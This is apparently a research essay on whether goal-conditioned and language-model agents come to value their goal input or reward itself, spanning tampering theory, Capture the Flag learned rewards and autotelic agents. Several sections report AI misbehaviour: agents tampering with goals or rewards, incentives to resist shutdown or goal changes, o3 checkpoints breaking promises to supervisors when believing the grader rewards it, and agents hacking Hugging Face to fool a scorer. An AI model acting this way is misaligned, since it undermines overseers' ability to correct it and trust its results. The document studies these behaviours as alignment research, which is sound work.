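Other remedies target how a model uses the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) finds that standard training makes a model overconfident in guessing the instruction from the scene, and changes the training so that the model stays uncertain and has to read the instruction. Fang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and exaggerate the instruction's effect on its movements, much as SIMA 1 does. With that effect measured against a separately trained vision-only policy, the method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this method also strengthens the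 model's tendency to recall an old place, because that tendency comes from the instruction too. They strengthened only the instruction's effect through the image and suppressed its direct effect, and success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

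## Whether agents come to value satisfying the goal input itself

A goal-conditioned agent could learn to bring about the outcome its goal input specifies (the outcome objective), or to make its goal input true, whatever that input is (the input objective). An XLand player with the goal of holding the purple sphere would fetch and hold it under either objective. As in the earlier lever example, the difference would show only if the player could change its own input.

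### Why training rewards both equally

Let g₀ be the goal input at the start of an episode and gₜ the input at step t. The outcome objective is to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g₀) ],

and the input objective is to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, gₜ) ].

In ordinary training, the program picks the goal and the agent can't change it. The input gₜ therefore equals g₀ at every step, and each policy gets the same score on both objectives. Training on more goals doesn't separate the objectives, because the two sums are equal in every episode whatever the goal. Changing the goal partway through, as Stooke and colleagues did with XLand players, doesn't separate them either if the agent has no influence over the change.

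### A switch that changes the goal

Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of achieving its goal. It can press a switch that changes its input, one step later, to a goal it would achieve with probability 0.9. The discount factor is 0.95, and we ignore other delays. Under the outcome objective, success at the new goal is worth nothing, so the agent compares 0.3 with 0 and doesn't press the switch. Under the input objective, it compares 0.3 with 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and presses it. It would press the switch even if the change took 21 steps, since 0.95²¹ × 0.9 is about 0.31.

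An agent that presses for this reason gives up its chance of achieving the supplied goal, so satisfying its input would count as a standing goal. An agent that doesn't press could still give some weight to satisfying its input. If it gives weight w to the input objective and 1 − w to the outcome objective, staying is worth 0.3 and pressing is worth 0.855w, so it presses only if w is above about 0.35. The experimenter could detect smaller weights by making the original goal harder. If the chance of success were 0.05, the agent would press whenever w was above about 0.06.

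The agent might also press the switch because it is experimenting, since XLand players move things around when they don't know how to reach a goal. To check, the experimenter could add another switch that changes the input to a goal with only a 0.1 chance of success. An agent that values satisfying the goal input should press only the switch that leads to the easier goal, while an agent that is just experimenting should press both.

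The two objectives also predict different behavior in other situations:

| Situation | Outcome objective | Input objective |
|---|---|---|
| The input is empty | The agent falls back on its defaults | It depends on whether an empty goal counts as satisfied |
| Two inputs conflict | It needs some way to tell which outcome its user wants | It pursues the easier one, or erases the other |
| Someone forges an input, and the agent knows | It keeps to the original goal | It pursues the forged goal |
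| The input is about to change | It may try to prevent any change | It prevents only changes to a harder goal |

Under XLand's rules, an option with no predicates is always true, so an agent with the input objective should leave a goal containing such an option unchanged, because it has already succeeded. A goal with no options is never true, so the agent should look for a switch that supplies an achievable goal.

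The forgery test works only if the agent can remember its original goal. An XLand player's memory never receives the goal, so it would probably follow a forged input whichever objective it had.

### The theory of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze agents that can change their own reward function. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. One setting determines the reward for each rock in a goal area, and another determines the reward for each diamond there. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by standing on its tile. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the settings initially reward rocks instead. Visiting a tile that represents the user corrects the settings.

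What the agent does depends on which settings it uses to evaluate the future. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the settings at step t, so it evaluates each state with the settings in force at the time. Its best plan is to set both to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with an alternative, in which the agent at step k evaluates every future state with its current settings and so maximizes Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ). This agent gains nothing by raising the settings.

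Such an agent may still have reason to protect its current settings. In the example, if it predicts that new settings would change its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks. But if it plans as though it will always act on its current settings, it has no reason to protect or change them, so it does not avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and it collects diamonds as intended.

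We can apply this theory to goal inputs by replacing Θ with g. The standard agent then has the input objective and presses the switch. The other two have the outcome objective and leave the switch alone. If somebody else is about to press it, the agent that foresees its own change of behavior tries to stop them, while the agent that plans as though its goal will never change lets them.

The usual training method for goal-conditioned agents seems to favor an agent that lets people change its goal. The goal-conditioned Bellman update evaluates the future as if the goal will stay the same. Under this update, pressing the switch is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, slightly less than the 0.3 for staying. If a programmer instead treats the input as part of the state, the update uses the new input after the switch, and pressing is worth 0.855. Two almost identical programs could therefore train opposite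 behavior if the agent has access to a switch during training. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that Q-learning, which uses this kind of update, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

It also matters which copy of the goal the agent changes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes altering the reward number in a log file from altering the reward that training uses. Likewise, if a switch changed only the input the agent sees and the program still rewarded the original goal, the agent would learn in training to leave the switch alone.

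Everitt and colleagues base their conclusions on assumptions that goal inputs can violate. They assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, but if other players could see an agent's goal, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. They also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen. But the instruction "fetch the butter from the fridge" implies that there is butter in the fridge, so an agent might want a new instruction for the information it would provide.

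An agent could also tamper with the evidence of success while leaving its goal unchanged. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds to its own camera, and it earns reward for them if the reward function relies on the camera. An XLand player that learned to judge success by its camera image might, in principle, be satisfied with a picture of a purple sphere.

#### Incentives to change or keep a goal

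*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a definition of goal tampering that fits the switch. It caps the value of each action that would change the goal at the value the action would have if the goal stayed the same. If the cap changes which action is best, the agent has an incentive to tamper. For an agent with the input objective, the cap lowers the value of pressing from 0.855 to 0.285, which makes staying the best action, so the agent has an incentive to tamper.

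Hudson argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, and reports that standard training leads to resistance even in very simple grid worlds. In the main example, an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designers forbid it to refuse, it gains by detouring to a button that disables the requests. If they reward it for accepting, it gains by triggering requests that nobody would otherwise have sent. This last incentive resembles the input objective, because the agent creates an instruction to earn reward for obeying it.

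Hudson's remedy rewards each action as soon as the agent chooses it. The reward is the action's estimated value for the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In the switch case, this should produce an agent that doesn't press the switch itself but accepts a new goal from its user.

### Does the agent represent its input at all?

Tampering theory describes what an agent would do if it optimized a particular objective, but it doesn't establish which objective a trained network has. Some programs are explicitly designed to optimize a particular objective. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace all its reward readings with the largest number available, about 10¹⁶. An agent that plans to maximize those readings should go straight to that tile.

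Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect trained networks to pursue reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the network gets better at noticing trash and moving it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but its training never led it to choose actions for the sake of the button. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

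The same argument applies to goal inputs. An XLand player receives its goal as a matrix that none of its actions can affect. Training strengthened the computations that turn "hold the purple sphere" into finding and lifting a sphere. The network did not need to represent the matrix as a part of the world that could change. The activity in XLand players that tracks success doesn't require a representation of "my input" either.

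Training on many tasks might weaken this argument. Practice at holding spheres strengthens the skills for holding spheres, but training on any goal would strengthen a tendency to make the goal input true, because that tendency helps with every goal. Turner replies to a parallel argument about reward that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. This reply shows that training on many tasks doesn't by itself determine which kind of agent results, but it gives no reason to think that agents that value satisfying the goal input are less likely.

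Turner's essay covers only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without building a model of the environment. Even these methods can train a network to model its situation and plan. A language model's pretraining data usually includes text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about them that raises the model's score. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had failed to account for this.

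### Evidence from game agents

A brief literature search found no experiment in which a trained game agent could change its own goal input, though one may exist. The closest tests concern reward. *REALab* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform for 3D tasks in which physical objects store the agent's feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses a version where the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent that pushes or throws a block corrupts it. Moving one block affects only the next timestep, while moving the other affects every later timestep. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering is less likely in this setup because the blocks are less involved in the tasks than people are in real tasks.

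Researchers could adapt this setup so that the blocks store the agent's goal, which is hard when the blocks are far apart and easy when they are close together. An agent with the input objective should push the blocks together when its goal is hard and leave them alone when it is easy.

The agent would first have to learn what the blocks do. If it learned this by moving them during training, the training program would have to reward it for either the old goal or the new one, and thereby teach it the corresponding objective. The researchers could instead freeze the network's weights and let the agent watch another player move the blocks while its own input changed. This would work only with an agent that can learn within an episode, as AdA can.

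### Language-model agents that pursue the score

In experiments with language models, researchers usually change the agent's goal themselves. In one test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT and Gemini models followed a newly specified goal much better than standard Qwen and Claude models did. This test measures how well an agent follows a changed goal input, but not whether the agent would try to change that input.

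More direct evidence comes from models trained on automatically graded tasks. Such a model could learn to do what the user wants or to get a high score. Pursuing the score differs from satisfying the input because the score may reward something that isn't in the instruction. But in both cases, training doesn't favor one objective over the other as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool,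 although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The models were checkpoints, saved partway through a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A test on falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result. However, the model was also instructed to finish the coding task, so a model that broke its promise was still pursuing a goal it had been given.

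Other tests avoid this problem by using style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The checkpoints' preferences changed much less when the grader wasn't one of the two sides. Training that teaches a model to cheat on tests had a stronger effect. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference, for one style choice on short programming tasks, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

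Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses prompts that contain an instruction and a hint that the opposite answer would earn reward. A late checkpoint often followed the hint, which seemed to determine its score. It did this more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3, but not when the field was labeled as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just acting on any hint it found. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning.

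Neither project shows that the models value the score for its own sake. A model might seek a high score to avoid retraining that would change some other goal, and both teams say their tests can't distinguish this from valuing the score itself. But Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent their graders internally. When Anthropic suppressed this representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on, including in games. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the evaluation organization METR says the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face were largely trying to understand and fool a test's scorer.

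These results are weak evidence about XLand players, because those agents never read about graders or observe their reward. Among game agents, SIMA 2 is more likely to value satisfying the goal input itself, because it is built on a language model. To test this, a researcher could give it a hard instruction and place a lever in the game that replaces the instruction with an easy one. A sign would explain what the lever does without telling SIMA 2 to pull it, because otherwise SIMA 2 might pull it just to obey the sign.

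## Learned internal rewards in Capture the Flag agents

DeepMind's For The Win (FTW) agent plays Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. It learns an internal reward during training and also receives that reward as an input, whereas a player in the later XLand work never observes its reward, which its designers chose. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 FTW agents together. *Science* published the work in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. The FTW agent has no goal input, since its task is always to win. If it has a goal of its own, the internal reward is an obvious place to look for it.

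### Why winning was too rare a signal

Two teams play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player must take the flag from the opponents' base and carry it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base. The agent sees the screen and acts 15 times a second, or 4,500 times in a game.

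The simplest reward would be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. But with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a win 30 seconds away counts for about 1% of its full value. A player who grabs a flag in the first minute gets almost no credit for it, and agents trained on this reward learned nothing.

FTW agents instead receive

rₜ = w(ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the game event that has just happened and w is a table with one weight for each of 13 kinds of event. Nine of these are captures, pickups and returns of a flag by the agent, its teammate or the opponents. The other four are tagging an opponent and being tagged, each with or without a flag involved.

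The designers chose the events and the sign of each weight. For example, an agent's own captures had a positive weight and its opponents' captures had a negative one. The sizes of the weights started out random, between 0.1 and 10. Training changed a weight only by raising or lowering it by 20%, which can't reverse its sign, so an agent could learn how much a pickup was worth compared with a tag, but not that pickups were bad.

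### Two training loops

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ],

which doesn't mention winning. The outer loop adjusts w to maximize the probability that the agent's team wins after the inner loop has trained a policy on w. It uses population-based training, which combines learning by each agent with selection among agents:

1. The agents play two against two, mostly with and against others of similar skill, and each learns from its own internal reward.
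2. From time to time, the training program compares an agent with another one. It uses their Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second.
3. If one agent is clearly weaker, it copies the other's network, reward table and training settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Each copied weight or setting then has a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. (One setting, which controls the agent's slower memory, changes differently.)
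5. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again, so that its policy has time to adapt.

Under the copying rule in the 2018 preprint, "the losing agent" copies the better one if an agent's estimated win probability is below 70%. Taken literally, this would apply even to an agent expected to win 60% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues more likely meant that an agent copied an opponent expected to beat it at least 70% of the time, which corresponds to a rating about 74 points higher or more.

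The reward tables changed slowly. Each of the 13 weights had a 5% chance of changing when an agent copied a table, so about half of all copies left the table unchanged. A weight needed four increases to double. An agent also copied the table and the network together, so a poor weight could spread because it happened to belong to a good player. DeepMind later used the same method to adjust the filter that selected XLand's training tasks.

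### Comparison with hand-set points

Quake's own scoring system served as a hand-set alternative to w. It gives 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 for a teammate's capture and 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag. Picking up a flag, returning one and tagging any other opponent earn 1 point each, and the other seven events earn nothing.

A chart in DeepMind's summary, *Capture the Flag* (2019), shows the FTW agents reaching an Elo rating of nearly 1,600. They passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. An agent that trained against itself with Quake's points as its reward never matched strong humans, and one rewarded only for winning stayed near a random player's rating of about 500.

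These agents differed in more than their rewards, because the FTW agents also trained in a population and had a memory that worked at two speeds. A fairer comparison is between a population trained on Quake's points and FTW agents without the two-speed memory, since the only difference is that the FTW agents had a learned reward. In a test with no opponents, where two copies of an agent collected as many flags as they could, the agents trained on Quake's points averaged 14 flags per match and the FTW agents without the two-speed memory averaged 23. The complete FTW agent averaged 37.

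The learned reward therefore seems to have helped, although collecting flags unopposed isn't the same as winning. It is less clear whether evolving w was responsible. Quake's points include no penalties, so the agents trained on them lost nothing when their opponents scored, whereas FTW agents were penalized for this from the start. Training another population with FTW's random starting values of w held fixed would show how much evolving them added.

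### How the weights changed

Jaderberg and colleagues plot three of the 13 weights over training. Early on, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents capturing the flag both doubled.

The agents defended their home base more often toward the end of training, in line with the larger penalty. They followed teammates very often midway through training, then mostly stopped. The link between the weights and the behavior is only a correlation, however. The opponents were also improving, and stronger attackers would make defense more worthwhile regardless of the weights.

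### Two tables that win equally often

Selecting for wins doesn't determine a unique table. Suppose agent A has a weight of 2 for picking up a flag and 0.5 for tagging an opponent, while agent B has these weights the other way round. Each can spend the game raiding the opponents' base or guarding its own. If we ignore discounting and all other events, their internal rewards per game are:

| Strategy | Pickups | Tags | Reward for A | Reward for B |
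|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | 6 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 8 | 17 |

Agent A learns to raid and agent B learns to guard. If each wins half its games, they have equal ratings and neither copies the other, so population-based training could keep both reward tables indefinitely.

Different tables can also produce the same behavior. In this example, raiding earns more whenever the weight for a pickup is larger than the weight for a tag. An agent with weights of 1 for a pickup and 0.6 for a tag would therefore raid just as A does, so agents with different tables may still pursue the same thing.

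Suppose a rule change makes guarding win only 30% of games, while pickups and tags stay the same. Guarding would still earn B an internal reward of 17, compared with 11 for raiding, so reinforcement learning would keep teaching B to guard. During training, B would give up wins for tags until it copied a better agent. This example doesn't show whether B would still do so after training.

### Whether the learned reward is the agent's own goal

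DeepMind's summary describes internal rewards as a way for agents to "generate their own internal goals", such as capturing a flag. This description has some basis. No designer decided how much a flag pickup was worth relative to a tag, and two agents in the same population can have different reward tables. The network receives the previous reward at every step, so the table can affect what a trained agent does. Part of the network's training was to predict rewards, so it probably also contains some information about which events its table favors.

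Each of these points has limits. The designers chose the events, the sign of each reward and the test of success. The agents' reward tables can differ, but copying between agents makes them more alike. Being able to predict a reward also isn't the same as wanting it.

The main objection is that w may only help the agent learn. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a method that fixes the policy an agent should learn, then searches for the reward values that teach it fastest. In a small grid with a goal and a lava square, the original rewards were 1 for the goal, −1 for the lava and −0.04 for each step. Reducing the goal reward to about 0.61 and the step penalty to about 0.02 raised the number of correct actions in the first 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364. The correct policy was the same in both cases, so the smaller goal reward is not a good reason to think the second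 agent wanted to reach the goal less.

The early weight on pickups could have worked the same way. An agent that can't yet bring a flag home can still learn to pick one up, and once it captures flags regularly, it needs less reward for pickups. If so, the changes in w reflect what the agent still had to learn.

Once the network's weights are frozen after training, the policy turns images, memory and the latest reward into actions. If the reward input no longer affects those actions, deleting the reward table would not change how the agent plays.

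### Changing the reward input of a trained agent

An experiment could settle whether a trained agent uses its internal reward during play. The experimenter would freeze the agent's network and change only the reward input, in three ways:

- Set the input to zero throughout the game.
- Swap the values for two events, so that a pickup produces the number the agent used to receive for a tag.
- Supply a large reward whenever the agent touches a particular rock, which has no effect on the match.

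If none of these changes affected the agent's play, the policy would no longer depend on w directly. If the agent played worse with the input at zero, it might have been using the reward as information. FTW agents have no direct access to the list of events, but each event produces its own reward value, so an agent could infer from the size of a reward that its teammate had just captured a flag out of sight. Swapping two values would then mislead it. The agent might also play worse because a constant zero was unfamiliar.

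The rock is the clearest test of whether the agent seeks the reward itself. If the agent kept going back to the rock while its opponents scored, it would be giving up wins for internal reward. If it didn't go back, that would be weaker evidence that it doesn't seek reward, because the frozen agent may be unable to learn within a single game that the rock produces reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues report no test of this kind. They did handicap trained agents, without retraining them, by discarding some of their successful tags. When this reduced the agents' tagging accuracy from 80% to 40%, their chance of beating Quake's scripted players fell from 100% to 90%. Altering the reward input would be a similarly small intervention.

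Even an agent that ignored its reward input could have a standing goal. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) describes networks that evolved to find a reward without receiving a reward signal. A bright square in the image marked the reward, and the amount each network collected was used only for selection. The networks still learned to explore and find the reward, and some had neurons that responded to the bright square. Selection had built the pursuit of an outcome into the networks. Likewise, training on w could have left an FTW agent with a preference for flags that no longer depends on w.

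To test for such a liking, the experimenter could add an extra flag that players can pick up but not capture, and let frozen copies of A and B play. If A went out of its way to pick up the extra flag, even when that hurt its chances of winning, and B didn't, the difference in their tables would be a plausible cause. The experimenter would still have to rule out habit and a mistaken belief that the extra flag could score.

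In the test without opponents, FTW agents trained on the complete game collected 37 flags per match, while those trained only to collect flags collected 44. Some of the difference could be time the first group spent guarding against absent opponents, which would be a small hint that agents keep doing things that are no longer useful. But the second group had practiced exactly this task, which could also explain the difference.

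### From evolved rewards to learned learning rules

The idea of selecting rewards by their results is older than FTW. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in a 2009 paper where rewards come from. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) explains that they defined the optimal reward function relative to a separate measure of fitness. The optimal reward can differ considerably from that measure. For example, if fitness is measured only by meals and an animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, a reward for drinking may still increase its fitness by leading it to eat more. In the FTW agent, winning serves as the measure of fitness.

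Singh and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, also redrew the usual diagram of an agent and its environment, dividing the environment into an external part and an internal part, such as an animal's own body. They placed the source of all rewards in the internal part, so a reward that a designer wrote by hand is just as internal as one that evolved. Calling w "internal" is therefore no reason to think it is the agent's own goal.

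The early experiments tried nearly every candidate reward function, which took a long time. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that evolved small programs or formulas for computing rewards. Other researchers adjusted rewards with gradient methods, which calculate which way to change each parameter. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), the first such method, from 2010, worked only for agents that plan by searching ahead, and a 2018 method extended the approach to agents that learn without a model of their environment.

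Oh, Hessel and colleagues went further in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by learning the rule that updates the agent. Their training tasks included grid worlds where the agent collected objects, each with a reward set by the environment. DeepMind's *disco rl* (2025) continues this work. A learned update rule changes how an agent learns from its rewards, so it is a weaker candidate for a goal than a learned reward table.

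In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each simulated agent inherits a slightly altered reward function from its parent and learns from it during its lifetime. Agents die of old age or hunger, and a reward function spreads if the agents that have it reproduce. The designers choose the rules for energy and death, but no program ranks the agents or makes the weaker ones copy the stronger, so these rewards are arguably more independent of the designers' aims than w is.

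*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that if rewards ultimately come from evolution, a formal account of goals needs a formal account of the evolutionary process that produces them. Such an account could explain why an agent has a particular reward function. But it wouldn't establish that the agent pursues what the function rewards, since agents can fail to do so, as the CoinRun agent did.

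## Agents that generate their own goals

The FTW agents learned how much each event in a match was worth to them, but DeepMind had already set winning as their task. Other agents choose their own tasks. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for any design in which the agent selects its own goals.

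*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as having three parts. A goal generator picks a goal at the start of each episode, a goal-conditioned policy pursues it, and a reward function scores the result. An XLand player is only the policy, since DeepMind's training program generated the goals and scored the results.

In each episode, an autotelic agent observes the starting state, picks a goal, acts on it and stores what happened. It then relabels some of the stored steps with other goals, computes its own rewards and updates its policy. It may also update how it generates goals and judges success. According to Colas and colleagues, the simplest autotelic agents learn only which goals to pick from a list that their designers wrote. More advanced ones also learn to represent goals or to judge success. The IMAGINE algorithm, for example,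 recombines phrases from goals it has already encountered, so an agent that knows "grasp the red lamp" and "grow the blue plant" might set itself the goal "grow the red lamp".

### Choosing goals by learning progress

As that example suggests, many of the goals an agent can generate are impossible, and others are too easy to teach it anything. One remedy is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty, as XLand's task filter did. But an agent may succeed half the time because the outcome depends on luck, in which case more practice won't help. Learning-progress selection instead favors goals on which the agent's success rate has been changing.

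Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, measure this change as absolute learning progress:

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|,

where C(g) is the estimated probability that the agent achieves goal g. The generator picks each goal with a probability proportional to its ALP, except in a fraction ε of episodes, when it picks at random. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.2. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting how to achieve.

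Suppose an agent has three goals, and ε has fallen to 0.3:

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | ALP | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a carrot | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 24% |
| Grow a plant | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 66% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |

Growing a plant accounts for 0.20 of the total progress of 0.25, or 80%. Its chance of selection is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 plus a third of the 0.3 reserved for random picks, or 0.66. The lion can be selected only by a random pick, so its chance is 0.1. Once the agent has mastered plants and its success rate stops changing, their ALP falls to 0 as well. Colas and colleagues also describe a variant that multiplies progress by the failure rate. Here, that would raise the plant's share of the nonrandom picks from 80% to about 95%, because the agent already grasps carrots well.

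Gaven and colleagues tested their method, MAGELLAN, in a text-based world where an agent can grasp objects, grow plants with water, and feed animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. If the agent kept a separate tally of successes for each goal, it couldn't estimate its chances on goals it hadn't tried. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict its own success from the text of the goal, so that practice on one goal also updated the estimates for similar ones.

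With these estimates, the agent reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. The only other method that did so needed experts to group the goals in advance. On goals the agent had not practiced, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tallies. MAGELLAN's average error was higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

### SIMA 2's practice loop

*SIMA 2* describes a similar loop that uses three models. A Gemini model called the task setter looks at the current state of a game and proposes an instruction that the agent, SIMA 2, can probably carry out. After SIMA 2 attempts it, another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The scored attempts become training data for SIMA 2. The task setter can also propose more practice on skills that score poorly.

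The SIMA Team first tried the loop in ASKA, the Viking game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To test the scoring separately, they began with a fixed set of tasks written by people, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than people with hours of experience in the game.

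The researchers then turned on the task setter and prompted it to focus on skills that help a player progress. SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu and got far enough to build a shelter within an hour, well beyond what it could do before practicing. They also ran the loop in interactive 3D environments generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model. SIMA 2 practiced in urban scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practiced.

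The same kind of model that supplied the reward also scored the agent on the fixed tasks and in the Genie 3 worlds, so some of the gain could be skill at getting high scores from that kind of model. The shelter is better evidence of ability, because building one requires real progress in the game. But the researchers gave SIMA 2 its instructions by hand in that test, so the result doesn't show that the agent had acquired aims of its own in ASKA. They had also chosen the purpose of the practice when they wrote the task setter's prompt.

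### Competence as a candidate standing goal

An autotelic agent drops each goal when the episode ends but keeps the rule it uses to select goals. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe how the agent moves from easier to harder goals until it has mastered every skill it can. We could say the agent has a standing goal of becoming more competent, and that description would predict many of its choices.

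It would not predict all of them. Suppose a door jams on alternate days, so the agent's success at opening it swings between 90% and 30%. If the generator compares one day with the next, the door's ALP is always 0.6, three times that of growing a plant in the example above. The generator would keep sending the agent back to the door even though the agent never got better at opening it, so the rule, like self reward-play in XLand, can favor change that achieves nothing.

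It also matters which part of the system contains the rule. In MAGELLAN, ordinary code picks the goal. The policy and the success estimator start from the same language model but have separate trained add-ons. The policy receives the goal in its prompt and is rewarded only for achieving it. If the goal is to grasp a carrot, the policy gets no reward for growing a plant, however much it might learn by doing so.

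The policy's reward even conflicts with the selection rule. With the probabilities in the table, the policy would succeed in about 55% of episodes (0.24 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.5). If it could pick its own goals and cared only about succeeding, it would grasp a carrot every time and succeed in 90%. So this kind of training gives little reason to expect a policy that seeks challenges for their own sake.

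In other systems, the generator is a trained network. Colas and colleagues describe systems that reward the generator for setting goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. Such a generator might develop a preference for challenging goals, but the policy would still earn its reward by achieving whatever goal the generator set.

#### Removing the generator

An experimenter could remove the generator to test whether the policy has picked up a preference for challenges. The policy would then have an empty goal input, a carrot within reach, and everything it needs to grow a plant, a task it can't yet do reliably. If it did nothing or kept grasping the carrot, the search for challenges probably came from the generator.

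If the policy worked on the plant, the experimenter would have to rule out another explanation. Learning-progress selection tends to pick harder goals as training goes on, so a policy that fell back on its most recent goals would also seem to prefer challenges. The experimenter could let the policy practice until growing plants was easy. A policy that had the goal of becoming more competent should then move on to something it hadn't mastered, while one acting from habit should keep growing plants. This would work only if the policy could still learn during the test.

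Even a policy that moved on might be seeking challenges only because it had no other goal. The experimenter could test this by telling it to fetch a carrot before a deadline and putting an unfamiliar puzzle off the route. If the policy stopped to work on such puzzles under many different instructions, missed deadlines as a result, and left each puzzle alone once it had solved it, that would be good evidence of a standing goal.

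### Language models without a selection rule

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let language models choose their own goals, without a separate goal generator, in an alchemy game that 175 people had already played. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions to brew, then guessed which two or four ingredients to add and in what order. Knowing some recipes helped players work out others. The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions, for which people received no extra pay. Each model played the game 50 times.

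People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did both more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed successfully more often than people during free play, mostly by reusing recipes they already knew, but did worse on the surprise test. Prompting GPT-5 to reason step by step hardly changed which goals it chose.

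Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, chose easy potions about as often as people did, practiced the recipes in cycles as many people do, and got nearly everything right when tested on the six potions.

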